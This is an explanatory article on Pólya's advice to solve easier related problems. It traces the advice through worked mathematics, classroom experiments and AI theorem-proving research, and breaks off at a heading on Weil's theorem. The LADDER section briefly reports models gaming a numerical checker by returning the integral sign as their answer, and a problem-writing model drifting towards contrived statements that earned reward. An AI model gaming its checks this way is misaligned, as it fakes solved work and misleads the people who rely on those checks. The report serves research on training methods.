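# Pólya's auxiliary problems: when solving an easier or related problem helps, in mathematics and in AI alignment research

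## What Pólya meant by an auxiliary problem

An auxiliary problem is one that someone works on because solving it may help with another, the original problem. Mathematicians have worked this way since antiquity, but the best-known account comes from the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya (1887–1985). In *How to Solve It*, Pólya (1945) told readers who were stuck to "try to solve first some related problem", and suggested looking for a more general problem, a more special one, an analogous one, or a part of the original. Teachers, programmers and researchers in artificial intelligence have repeated the advice ever since.

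Pólya wrote the book in German while he was in Zürich, and four publishers rejected the English version before Princeton University Press took it. It sold more than a million copies. The book centres on a two-page list of questions in four phases: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out, and looking back at the result. Most of the remaining pages form a dictionary that explains the questions with small examples, many from school algebra and geometry. The advice on related problems belongs to the second phase, for when a solver sees no direct connection between the data and the unknown.

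Pólya called his subject heuristic, an old name for the study of how people discover things. Today, a heuristic is a single rule of thumb that suggests what to try but guarantees nothing. Pólya wrote that heuristic reasoning is good in itself, but "What is bad is to mix up heuristic reasoning with rigorous proof", and that it is worse to pass off heuristic reasoning as proof.

### Five ways to change a problem

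Specialization means moving from a problem to one of its special cases. Someone proving a statement about all triangles may try it on equilateral triangles first.

Generalization goes the opposite way, to a wider or stronger problem that contains the original. The wider problem need not be harder, as one of Pólya's examples shows. The task is to find a plane that passes through a given straight line and cuts a given regular octahedron (the solid with eight triangular faces) into two equal volumes. The more general problem allows any solid with a centre of symmetry, meaning that each point of the solid has a partner directly opposite through the centre. Every plane through the centre of such a solid halves its volume, so the answer is the plane through the line and the centre. Pólya remarks that inventing the general problem was the main achievement and left only a minor part of the work.

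Analogy means turning to a problem about different objects that have a similar structure. To find the sphere through the four corners of a tetrahedron, a solver may recall how to find the circle through the three corners of a triangle. The lines that bisect the triangle's sides at right angles meet at the circle's centre. Similarly, the planes that bisect the tetrahedron's edges at right angles meet at the sphere's centre.

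The list that opens Pólya's *How to Solve It* also contains the instruction "Keep only a part of the condition, drop the other part". Computer scientists call this relaxation, which means dropping or weakening a condition and solving the resulting problem.

Decomposition means splitting a problem into parts and solving them separately. The solver must then combine the solved parts into a solution to the whole problem, a step called composition. Pólya's dictionary has an entry on "decomposing and recombining", which he illustrates with the crossword clue "Do the walls again, back and forth" for a seven-letter word. "Again" suggests that the answer starts with RE. "Back and forth" suggests that it reads the same in both directions, so it should end with ER. "Do the walls" suggests papering, which gives the three middle letters and the answer REPAPER. The parts fit together easily here, but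 in other problems solving one part can undo another.

### Profit, risk and the way back

Pólya's simplest auxiliary problem comes from the equation

x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0.

A reader who can solve quadratic equations but has never met one of the fourth degree may notice that x⁴ is the square of x². Writing y for x² gives

y² − 13y + 36 = 0.

The left side factors as (y − 4)(y − 9), so y is 4 or 9. Then x² is 4 or 9, and x is 2, −2, 3 or −3. The solver changed the unknown from x to y, then used the substitution to find x.

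Pólya calls two problems equivalent when the solution of each involves the solution of the other. Mathematicians often replace problem A by an equivalent problem B, B by C, and so on until they reach one they can solve at sight. Each step needs checking, because narrowing the condition loses solutions and widening it adds false ones. For example, going from x² = 9 to x = 3 loses −3, and multiplying x² = 9 by x adds 0. A solver who makes both kinds of mistake in one chain "may lose track of the original problem completely".

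The transfer argument is the reasoning that shows how a solution of the auxiliary problem helps solve the original. For this equation it takes one line, but it is a separate step and can go wrong. In x⁴ + 5x² − 36 = 0, for example, the same substitution gives y = 4 or y = −9, but no real number has the square −9, so only y = 4 leads to real solutions.

After solving an auxiliary problem, one still has to return to the original. In a foreword to the Penguin edition of Pólya's *How to Solve It*, the mathematician Ian Stewart describes a puzzle in which three kitchen appliances A, B and C must be joined to plugs a, b and c by cables that do not cross. A topologist, who studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching, imagines the floor is made of putty and swirls A and B round until they swap places. The cables are then easy to lay, but to solve the original puzzle one has to swirl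 the putty back with the cables lying on it. Stewart admits that mathematicians often leave out this last step, which confuses their students.

Many useful auxiliary problems are not equivalent to the original. Pólya calls the passage between a more ambitious problem and a less ambitious one a unilateral (one-way) reduction. Solving the more ambitious problem would completely settle the other, but the reverse would give at best some information about the more ambitious one.

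Finding the diagonal of a rectangular box with edges a, b and c is an example of this. Finding the diagonal of a rectangle is the less ambitious problem, because setting c = 0 in the formula for the box gives the formula for the rectangle. By Pythagoras, the diagonal of the box's floor is √(a² + b²). This diagonal and the upright edge c form a second right triangle, whose hypotenuse is the diagonal of the box, so Pythagoras gives √(a² + b² + c²). Pólya distinguishes between using an auxiliary problem's result and using its method. Here the solver does both, by using the length of the floor's diagonal and applying Pythagoras again to the second triangle.

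Sometimes the auxiliary problem is trivial, and all the difficulty is in showing how its solution carries over to the original problem. Suppose two ships sail straight courses at constant speeds, and we want to know how close they come to each other. If one of them lay at anchor, the answer would be the perpendicular distance from it to the other ship's course. This special case is useful only once we add that motion is relative. Giving both ships the same extra velocity doesn't change the distance between them at any moment, and if that velocity cancels the second ship's own, the second ship stands still. Pólya calls the observation about relative motion a "supplementary remark".

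Pólya warned that working on an auxiliary problem takes time away from the original, and that this time may be lost if the attempt fails. He knew of no infallible method for choosing a good one. A solver might choose a problem because it looks more accessible, is instructive, has aesthetic appeal, or is simply new when the solver has grown tired of the original. None of these reasons ensures that its solution will lead back to the original problem. Pólya still recommended the habit of looking for auxiliary problems, and compared people who lack it to an insect that keeps flying at the same closed windowpane while the next window, through which it came in, stands open.

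### A square in a triangle

The task is to draw a square inside a given triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other two sides. Most people find it hard to start, because the square's size and position must both be right at the same time.

We can relax the problem by dropping the condition that the fourth corner lie on the third side, while keeping the other three corners where they belong. This is easy. We choose a point low on the left side, drop a perpendicular to the base, and draw the square to the right of it. But infinitely many squares meet the remaining conditions. Pólya's list also has a question for this situation: how can the unknown vary? In his classroom dialogue, the teacher tells the student to draw more squares, small and large, and watch the fourth corner. The fourth corners seem to lie on a straight line. Pólya writes that a student who guesses this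 has got the idea of the solution, and he leaves the proof to the reader.

To prove this with coordinates, let the base run from (0, 0) to (c, 0) and put the apex at (p, h). The left side then runs from (0, 0) to (p, h), so a square of side s has its upper left corner at (ps/h, s). The fourth corner is s further right, at (ps/h + s, s), which is s times the fixed point (p/h + 1, 1). As s grows, the fourth corner therefore moves along a single ray from the left end of the base.

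To construct the square, we first draw any small square with two corners on the base and a third on the left side. We then draw a line from the left end of the base through the small square's fourth corner and extend it to the right side. The line meets that side at the fourth corner of the square we want, which determines the other three. If the triangle has base c and height h, the square has side ch/(c + h), so a triangle with base 6 and height 3 gives a square of side 2.

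A single solution of the relaxed problem solves the original only by luck, so the transfer argument uses the whole family of solutions. We restore the dropped condition and pick out the one member that satisfies it. This works because the fourth corner moves along a straight line. If it moved along a complicated curve, a ruler and compasses might not be enough to find where the curve crosses the third side. If one of the angles at the base is obtuse, a lower corner of the square falls outside the base, and no such square exists. Pólya's list covers this case with an early question about whether it is possible to satisfy the condition at all.

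### The inventor's paradox

A solver can also move to a harder-looking problem. Consider the sums

1, 1 + 1/4, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9, and so on up to 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n².

The claim is that they are all below 2. The natural tool is mathematical induction, which means proving the claim for n = 1 and then proving that whenever it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1.

The base case holds, since 1 is less than 2, but the inductive step fails. Suppose the sum up to 1/n² is below 2. The next sum is larger by 1/(n + 1)², which could push it past 2 if the old sum was close enough. If we know only that the first nine terms sum to less than 2, their sum could be 1.995, and adding 1/100 would bring it to 2.005.

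Now try to prove more, namely that the sum up to 1/n² is at most 2 − 1/n. For n = 1 this reads 1 ≤ 1, which is true. For the step, assume it for n and add the next term. The new sum is at most

2 − 1/n + 1/(n + 1)²,

and it should be at most 2 − 1/(n + 1). That will be so if

1/(n + 1)² ≤ 1/n − 1/(n + 1).

The right side equals 1/(n(n + 1)), which is larger than 1/(n + 1)² because n is smaller than n + 1. So the induction step holds, and the stronger claim is true for every n. The original claim follows because 2 − 1/n is less than 2. The transfer argument is usually this short when the auxiliary problem is the more ambitious one.

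Pólya calls this the inventor's paradox: "The more ambitious plan may have more chances of success." In a proof by induction, one assumes the claim for n and proves it for n + 1. A stronger claim is harder to prove but also gives one more to assume, and here the stronger assumption more than makes up for the added difficulty. In *Inventor's Paradox*, a collection of such cases on the website Cut the Knot, Alexander Bogomolny lists this inequality among several statements that are easier to prove in a stronger form. He adds that "more ambitious" need not mean "more general". Pólya made the octahedron problem easy by widening the class of solids, whereas the stronger inequality makes a sharper claim about the same objects.

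Pólya's example of a sharper claim is about sums of cubes. The sums 1, 1 + 8, 1 + 8 + 27 and 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 are 1, 9, 36 and 100, all of them squares. "The sum of the first n cubes is a square" is too vague for induction, because it doesn't specify which square. But these are the squares of 1, 3, 6 and 10, which equal 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. With the sharper claim that the sum is (1 + 2 + … + n)², the inductive step is a routine check that successive squares of this form differ by (n + 1)³.

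People who quote the paradox tend to leave out its proviso that the ambitious plan must rest on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present" and not on pretension. The bound 2 − 1/n rests on the fact that each term 1/k² after the first is less than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. When one adds these differences to the first term, nearly everything cancels and 2 − 1/n is left. Without such a reason, a stronger claim may well be false. Somebody who computed the first 21 of these sums would find them all below 1.6 and might try to prove that all the sums are, but the 22nd is about 1.6005.

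### What special cases cannot do

A single special case can refute a general statement. Pólya takes the claim that in every triangle the radius r of the inscribed circle and the radius R of the circumscribed circle add up to at most the longest altitude H. For an equilateral triangle, r + R equals H, so the claim holds. It also holds for a very thin isosceles triangle, where r approaches zero and R approaches half of H. But as an isosceles triangle flattens and the angle at the top approaches 180°, the altitudes shrink towards zero while R grows without limit, so the claim is false. Pólya advises trying extreme cases because people who invent generalizations are apt to overlook them.

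If statement A implies B, and B turns out to be true, this favourable case makes A more credible but does not prove it. Pólya calls this pattern a heuristic syllogism and points out that it gives the direction of the change in confidence but not its size, so two reasonable people can disagree about how much more credible A has become.

A conjecture Pólya made in 1919 shows how far the pattern can mislead. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. Counting repetitions, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, 10 = 2 × 5 has two, and 1 has none. Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. For n = 10, exactly half do (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8). The conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

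Pólya's conjecture is false, but the evidence for it looks very good until the first counterexample, at 906,150,257. Numbers with an odd count of prime factors (counting repeats) tie with those with an even count at 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, 40, 96 and 586, then stay strictly ahead until another tie at 906,150,256. At the next number, those with an even count take the lead for the first time.

Finding where the conjecture might fail took a theory of why the two counts should or should not balance, rather than a search through one number after another. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that the conjecture must fail somewhere, using a theoretical argument backed by computation, but his proof did not identify a specific number. R. Sherman Lehman gave an explicit counterexample in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest one, 906,150,257, in 1980. A solver can see which cases of the triangle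 problem are extreme and go straight to them, but 906,150,257 doesn't look extreme, and the hundreds of millions of cases before it were all alike in the respect that mattered.

### Hilbert and Noether on which way to go

The German mathematician David Hilbert gave similar advice long before Pólya's book, in *Mathematical Problems*, the 1900 Paris lecture in which he presented his famous list of open questions. He said that mathematicians may get stuck because they have missed the more general standpoint from which their problem is one link in a chain of related problems, or because they have not fully solved simpler problems. He thought that specialization was even more important than generalization, and that perhaps most failures had the second cause.

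He added the condition that, after finding the easier problems, one has to solve them with tools as perfect as possible and concepts that can be generalized. Someone who measures the diagonal of a 3-by-4 rectangle with a ruler gets the right answer, 5, but has no method to use on the box. Pythagoras' theorem also gives 5, and it works again in the upright triangle. So whether an easier problem helps depends a good deal on how one solves it.

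Pólya preferred specialization to generalization, and treated the preference as a matter of temperament. *Pólya on Mathematical Abilities* (Kilpatrick, 2011) includes parts of a 1978 interview in which he joked about Emmy Noether, the algebraist who did much to recast her subject in terms of abstract structures: "She was for generalization; I was for specialization." He said there are up monkeys and down monkeys, and that he was a down monkey, who liked to start from something tangible. When Hilbert needed an assistant for his work on the foundations of mathematics, the candidates were Pólya and Paul Bernays. Hilbert chose Bernays, which Pólya called enormous luck for science and for himself.

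The examples suggest that the choice between generalizing and specializing depends on more than temperament. It also depends on what makes the problem hard. Generalizing helped with the octahedron because the problem included details that didn't affect the answer, and the more general problem left them out. Specializing helped with the ships because, as Pólya puts it, there was "too much variety" in the possible positions and speeds. A solver can ask which of these difficulties he faces, though he may only find out by trying.

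Pólya told Kilpatrick that he had also tested the rules himself, on a counting problem connected with chemistry that he picked for the purpose from the mathematical diary of his colleague Adolf Hurwitz, and that his well-known counting method came out of it. This is weak evidence for the rules, because it is a single success by the man who wrote them, on a problem he had chosen as suitable. Students who tried to follow the rules have had more mixed results.

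### The popular version, and AI alignment

The advice now circulates mostly as one sentence, which says that if you can't solve a problem, "there is an easier problem you can solve: find it". This version heads a one-page summary of Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1957) on the website of the mathematics department at the University of California, Riverside. In his foreword to the 2004 edition of the book, John Conway instead writes "there is an easier problem you *can't* solve: find it" (emphasis added), without giving a reference. Neither version appears in Pólya's two-page list, or in his dictionary entries on auxiliary problems and on what to do if you cannot solve the proposed problem. The list has only the more cautious question "Could you imagine a more accessible related problem?", so the slogan may be something Pólya said aloud or somebody's paraphrase.

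The two wordings give different advice. Knowing that there is an easier problem one can solve is little help, because this is true of every problem and most easy relatives of a hard problem are worthless. In Conway's version, the solver keeps shrinking the problem for as long as it stays hard. This clears away everything but the difficulty, which leaves a better problem to work on than one that has become easy because the difficulty is gone.

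AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field have good reason to borrow Pólya's advice, because they cannot attack much of their original problem directly. It concerns systems that may be more capable than the people who have to check their work, including systems that nobody has built yet, and waiting for a serious failure in order to study it would defeat the purpose. So researchers work on substitutes. Some build toy models, which are deliberately small systems that they can examine in full. Others have a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a substitute for a human supervising a more capable machine. Others use fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples, to see how far the effects of a narrow lesson spread. Some split a question that is too hard to judge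 into parts that a person can check. These methods are forms of specialization, analogy, relaxation and decomposition. But alignment researchers seldom have a transfer argument as firm as the relativity of motion to take them from the small system to the large one, so they mostly have to rely on experiments with existing systems.

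## Experiments on students and on theorem-proving programs

Pólya backed his advice with worked examples and his own experience, which leaves open whether it helps anyone else. Early studies gave mixed results. *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) describes several of them. D. J. Goldberg taught heuristics in a number theory course for non-mathematics majors and found some evidence that the students became better at constructing proofs. J. F. Lucas did the same in calculus classes. The students who learned heuristics studied for less time and checked their work more, but too many other things varied to draw a clear conclusion. J. P. Smith found that general heuristics may carry over to new problems less than one would hope.

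Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who had moved into research on teaching, wanted a setting in which he could hold more things constant.

### Seven students and five strategies

Seven advanced undergraduates in science and mathematics at Berkeley volunteered. Schoenfeld picked four at random to learn heuristics and used the other three as controls. All seven took a five-problem test, worked through 20 practice problems over two weeks, and then took a second five-problem test, thinking aloud as they worked. They had 20 minutes for each test problem. Both groups spent the same time on the same practice problems and saw the same solutions.

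The heuristics group also had a list of five strategies:

- draw a diagram
- if the problem contains a whole number n, work out the first few cases and look for an argument by induction
- argue by contradiction, or prove the contrapositive
- try a similar problem with fewer variables
- set subgoals

Notes beside each solution showed this group where a strategy came in.

The four students who learned the strategies increased the number of problems they solved completely from 2 to 5, 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 0 to 2. Of the three controls, one stayed at 2, one rose from 1 to 2 and one fell from 2 to 1. If the lessons had made no difference, the chance that all four students in the heuristics group would gain more than every control would have been 1 in 35.

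One problem on the second test asked for a proof that, for positive numbers p, q, r and s,

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1)/(pqrs) ≥ 16.

The left side is a product of four factors of the same form, so a solver can start with one variable and prove that (x² + 1)/x ≥ 2. Since (x − 1)² is never negative, x² + 1 ≥ 2x, and dividing both sides by the positive number x gives the result. Multiplying four such inequalities gives 16 on the right. Three of the four students in the heuristics group solved the problem. None of the three controls did, though one came close. The other two began doing algebra with all four variables and were far from a solution when time ran out.

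The groups differed most on a problem about how many subsets a set of n elements has. Sets with one, two and three elements have 2, 4 and 8 subsets. Each new element doubles the number, because every existing subset can be kept as it is or have the new element added. All four students in the heuristics group solved this problem. None of the controls solved it or tried small values of n, although they had studied four solutions that used induction. They still remembered the practice problems afterwards and could quote some of them almost word for word.

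On the problems meant for contradiction and for subgoals, the two groups did about equally well.

The conditions were very favourable to the heuristics. The students had the list in front of them during the second test. Every five minutes Schoenfeld told both groups to stop and reconsider, and told the heuristics group to look at the list as well. That group had also practised one strategy per session, while the control group had the problems in mixed order. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the strategies from the effects of the reminders and the order. The reminders clearly mattered. One student knew the fewer-variables strategy and had it on the list in front of her, but she kept calculating with all four variables until the first reminder. She then looked at the list, chose the right strategy and solved the problem.

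Schoenfeld's next experiment, published in 1982, was closer to ordinary teaching. Eleven students took a month-long course in problem solving, and eight controls took a course in programming. The problem-solving students improved much more, including on problems unlike those in their course. But their course also taught them to keep track of their own progress, so the improvement can't be attributed to heuristics alone.

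### One name for many strategies

Looking back at the poor result for subgoals, Schoenfeld concluded that the word covered many different skills, and that it had been naive to expect students to learn them from a handful of problems. His 1985 book *Mathematical Problem Solving* makes the same point about "examine special cases", the heuristic Pólya called specialization, which also covers many different skills.

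For a problem that contains a whole number n, the cases to try are n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The sum

1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + … + 1/(n(n + 1))

then comes to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. This suggests the formula n/(n + 1), which induction confirms.

To see what happens to the roots of a polynomial when you reverse the order of its coefficients, it helps to choose polynomials whose roots are easy to find. For example, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) has roots 2 and 3. Reversing the coefficients gives 6x² − 5x + 1 = (2x − 1)(3x − 1), which has roots 1/2 and 1/3. Each root seems to turn into its reciprocal, and substituting 1/x for x shows that this always happens if no root is zero.

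In a third problem, each term of a sequence is the average of the two before it, and the task is to find the sequence's limit. The helpful special case starts with 0 and 1, continues 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and approaches 2/3. Any other two starting terms only shift and stretch this sequence, so the limit is always two thirds of the way from the first term to the second.

Learning to try n = 1, 2, 3 does not lead a student to think of trying factored polynomials or starting at 0 and 1. Each of these strategies also has a different way back to the original problem. Schoenfeld argued that students have to learn these narrower strategies one by one, including how to recognise the problems each one suits.

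### Students who never turned back

Even a student who knows the right strategy may not stop to use it. Schoenfeld later collected more than a hundred recordings of students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose a direction and kept to it whatever happened.

In one recording, two students had to find the largest triangle that fits inside a given circle. They guessed that it was equilateral and were still calculating its area when the 20 minutes ran out. When Schoenfeld asked how the area would help them, they could not say. They had picked a reasonable auxiliary problem, a special case they could solve, but they had no transfer argument, since the area of one triangle doesn't show that every other triangle is smaller.

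This led Schoenfeld to treat how people manage their own work as a separate factor in problem solving. In his later scheme, which O'Neil and Schacter summarise, problem solving depends on knowledge of facts and procedures, heuristics, control, and beliefs about what mathematics is. Control covers how people divide their time and whether they notice that an approach is failing. His 1979 experiment provided some of this control for the students by giving them a reminder every five minutes.

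### Sceptical reviews

In 1979 the mathematics educator Edward Begle reviewed the research on problem-solving strategies in *Critical Variables in Mathematics Education*. He concluded that a strategy's success often depended on the particular problem and student, and that the hope of finding a few strategies to teach everyone was far too simplistic.

In a 1992 survey of the field, Schoenfeld answered that Pólya's heuristics describe what good solvers do, but not in enough detail for others to do it. People can recognise a strategy they already know from such a description but can't learn a new one from it. On this view, the disappointing studies had tested broad labels, and teachers should teach the narrower strategies each label covers.

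Richard Lesh and Judith Zawojewski objected in a 2007 handbook chapter that a short list of heuristics is too general to be very useful, while a list detailed enough to follow is so long that the main difficulty is knowing which item to use. The student with the unread list shows that this difficulty is real. But their objection is to teaching heuristics as a list, and it doesn't settle whether working on an easier problem helps people who actually do it.

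### Practising on variations of a hard problem

Researchers can test that question separately with programs. They can build one heuristic into a program's training, so that it always works on easier versions of a problem without having to select that strategy. They can then run the same program without the easier versions and have a computer check thousands of answers. An experimenter can't do this with students, who bring years of habits to the test and can't forget a solution they have seen.

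Easier problems should also help a program because they give it some successes to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. If every attempt fails, training has no right ones to reinforce.

The best-known program that used easier versions in this way is AlphaProof, which works in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it worked on that year's contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. People translated each problem into Lean. AlphaProof then generated variations of the problem and searched for steps that would prove or disprove them. Each proof that passed the check helped train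 the language model that suggests steps. AlphaProof repeated this cycle until it had fully solved the original problem.

On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2024) summarised an interview in which Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave examples of variations. The program might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound. A proof for even numbers leaves the odd ones open, but the program doesn't have to derive the full result from it, because Lean can check a proof of the original statement directly. Training on the special case makes useful steps more likely in the next attempt at the original.

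AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, they took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. We can't tell from the contest result alone how much the variations contributed, because AlphaProof had already trained on millions of other problems.

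Provers have improved much since then. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, note that a later system, Seed-Prover, solves 99.6% of MiniF2F, a standard set of 488 olympiad and undergraduate problems. Seed-Prover uses a large language model that writes proofs as text and relies heavily on feedback from Lean.

### Chains of easier integrals

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) compares training with and without easier problems, using indefinite integrals, which ask for a function whose derivative is the given one. The method uses a list of changes that tend to make an integral easier or harder, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. A program picks a few of these changes at random and prompts a language model to write new versions of a given integral. It then repeats this on the new versions, producing a tree up to three levels deep. The model trains on the whole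 tree, and the program checks each answer numerically at five random points.

The first experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model by current standards. Simonds and Yoshiyama collected 110 integrals that were too hard for it, kept 100 for the test and generated about 500 variants of each of the other ten. Before training, the model solved 1% of the test integrals, or 2% with ten attempts at each. After training on the variants, it solved 82%. When it trained only on the ten original integrals, its score never rose above 3% and fell to zero within 30 training steps.

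The difference is enormous, but the variants were mostly easier than the original ten integrals, and there were about 500 times as many of them. Simonds and Yoshiyama credit the gradual slope of difficulty. Quantity matters, however, since their scores kept rising as they added variants. To confirm their explanation, one would also have to train the model on 5,000 integrals as hard as the original ten.

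Nor did the program always succeed in making a problem easier. One of the published chains runs

∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx → ∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx → ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx → ∫ 1/x² dx.

The first denominator is (x² + 1)², so the original integral simplifies at once to the third one, whose answer is arctan x. The second integral was supposed to be the first step down, but it is much harder than the original. Solving it requires factoring x⁴ + 1 into two quadratics that involve √2, and the answer contains logarithms as well as arctangents. Many other variants were also harder than the integrals they came from, and about 8% were so hard that a computer algebra system could not solve them within five seconds. These variants did little harm, because one that the model never solves earns no reward and only wastes computing time, whereas a student who picks a bad auxiliary problem may lose the whole 20 minutes.

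A second experiment came closer to what Pólya had in mind. Simonds and Yoshiyama took a larger model, with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it on variants of old qualifying exams for MIT's Integration Bee, a yearly contest in solving integrals. Its score on the 20 questions of the 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%. For each question the model still got wrong, the program generated about 800 variants of that question, trained the model on them and let it try the question again. This raised the score to 90%.

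The last figure is slightly inflated, because a question counted as solved if the model got it right at any point during this extra training. But giving the model 100 attempts at each question without the extra training worked less well. A model that got the extra training without first practising on the old exams solved none of the questions that the better-prepared model had gained.

All this depends on the checker. In early runs, models sometimes passed the numerical check by returning the integral sign itself as the answer, and Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters to catch answers like this.

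### Choosing which easier problem to make

The choice of easier problems matters more over a longer run. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean. In each round, one copy of the model, the solver, attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem still unsolved, a second copy, the conjecturer, wrote a simpler related problem, which the solver also attempted. Both copies were trained throughout. The conjecturer received no reward for a problem that the solver never solved, or for one among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, its reward rose as the solver's success rate fell, so two successes in eight attempts gave a reward of 0.75.

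Bailey and colleagues multiplied this reward by a score from a third copy, the guide, which rated how relevant the new problem was to the unsolved theorem and how clearly it was stated. In one case late in training, the conjecturer wrote a special case of an unsolved theorem about side lengths by fixing the order of the lengths. This was sensible because a proof of the original theorem has to cover the possible orders.

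Bailey and colleagues extrapolate the curves to estimate that their method would eventually solve 7% more of the theorems than the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, their model had solved more theorems than a model almost a hundred times its size solved with four attempts at each. The gain over ordinary training is far smaller than in the integral experiment, but it is probably a better guide to what easier problems add, because the solver started with considerable skill and the comparison method also had thousands of theorems to learn from.

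Without the guide, the conjecturer still earned rewards for problems that were hard but solvable, and it drifted towards long, contrived statements that didn't help with the unsolved theorems. More than 80% of its problems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B". The conjecturer also degenerated when Bailey and colleagues stopped showing it the unsolved theorems. So a problem had to be related to the original as well as being at the right level of difficulty.

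Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, explain mathematically when a program can expand the set of theorems it can prove in this way. They model theorems as points in a network, with links between theorems of similar meaning. If the network is well connected, a program that invents new theorems by following links at random can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. It is a separate question whether real mathematics is well connected in this sense, and the program would not be able to prove a hard theorem that had no easier neighbours.

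On the same 3,323 theorems, *CompassPlay* (2026) builds new problems from theorems the program has already proved, and favours those that would push the solver's training in the same direction as the known proof. This resembles Pólya's last phase, in which the solver looks back and asks where else the result or the method might be useful.

Another approach leaves the problem unchanged but reveals part of the solution. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learned nothing throughout training from most of the problems it could not solve at the start. To address this, a stronger model wrote out a solution in steps, and the weaker model was shown most of the steps at first, then gradually fewer until it had to solve the problem alone. This avoids the search for a relevant easier problem, but it requires a stronger model that can already solve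 the original one.

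## The Riemann hypothesis and its version for polynomials

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. In the 1940s André Weil proved an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems. Weil's theorem made the original more credible but did not imply it, and for some eighty years nobody could adapt a proof of the analogous statement to the original. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the original that he had found with the company's model Claude. Its method was developed from a proof of the analogous statement.

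### The error in counting primes

Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these densities from 2 to x gives an estimate for the number of primes up to x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 129. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of √x ln x. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes this bound as the best possible control over the count. The bound is close to what chance would produce, since the number of heads in x coin tosses also tends to differ from x/2 by an amount on the order of √x.

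Riemann put the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which extends to complex numbers s. He found an exact formula for counting primes, in which each zero of this function adds a wave to the estimate. (The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are harmless.) A zero with real part β adds a wave whose height grows roughly like x^β. The zeros come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so the waves are smallest if every real part is 1/2, and this is what Riemann conjectured. A single zero with real part 0.9 would ruin the bound, because x^0.9 is 10¹⁸ when x is 10²⁰, while √x is only 10¹⁰.

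### Irreducible polynomials in place of primes

The smallest finite field has two elements, 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Polynomials with coefficients in this field behave much like whole numbers. One can add and multiply them, and divide them with remainder. Each factors in only one way into irreducible polynomials, which do not factor further and play the role of primes. For example, x² + 1 factors as (x + 1)², because the middle term 2x is zero, but x² + x + 1 is irreducible.

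Division by a whole number t leaves t possible remainders, and division by a polynomial of degree n leaves 2ⁿ. So 2ⁿ is the natural size of such a polynomial, and its base-2 logarithm, n, corresponds to ln t. This suggests that about one in n of the 2ⁿ polynomials of degree n is irreducible, or about 2ⁿ/n in total.

An old formula gives the exact number. Write I(d) for the number of irreducible polynomials of degree d. The field with 2ⁿ elements contains d roots of each irreducible polynomial whose degree d divides n, and every element is a root of exactly one of them. Sorting the elements by their polynomials therefore shows that the numbers d × I(d), added over all divisors d of n, come to 2ⁿ. There are two irreducible polynomials of degree 1 (x and x + 1) and one of degree 2, so for degree 4

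1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 4 × I(4) = 16,

which gives I(4) = 3. For degree 5 the equation is 2 + 5 × I(5) = 32, which gives 6.

| Degree n | Polynomials | Irreducible | Estimate 2ⁿ/n | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 102.4 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 52,377 | 52,428.8 | 51.8 |

The error comes entirely from the divisors of n smaller than n, which are at most n/2. Together they contribute less than 2 × 2^(n/2), so after division by n the error is below 2 × 2^(n/2)/n. Since 2^(n/2) is the square root of 2ⁿ, this is the bound the Riemann hypothesis would lead us to expect.

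The polynomial version was so easy to prove that it revealed little about the primes. The zeta function for these polynomials is the sum of 1/size^s over all of them, and there are 2ⁿ polynomials of size 2ⁿ. Writing u for 1/2^s turns the sum into 1 + 2u + 4u² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 2u). This fraction is never zero, so the zeta function has no zeros that could violate the hypothesis.

### Weil's theorem about curves

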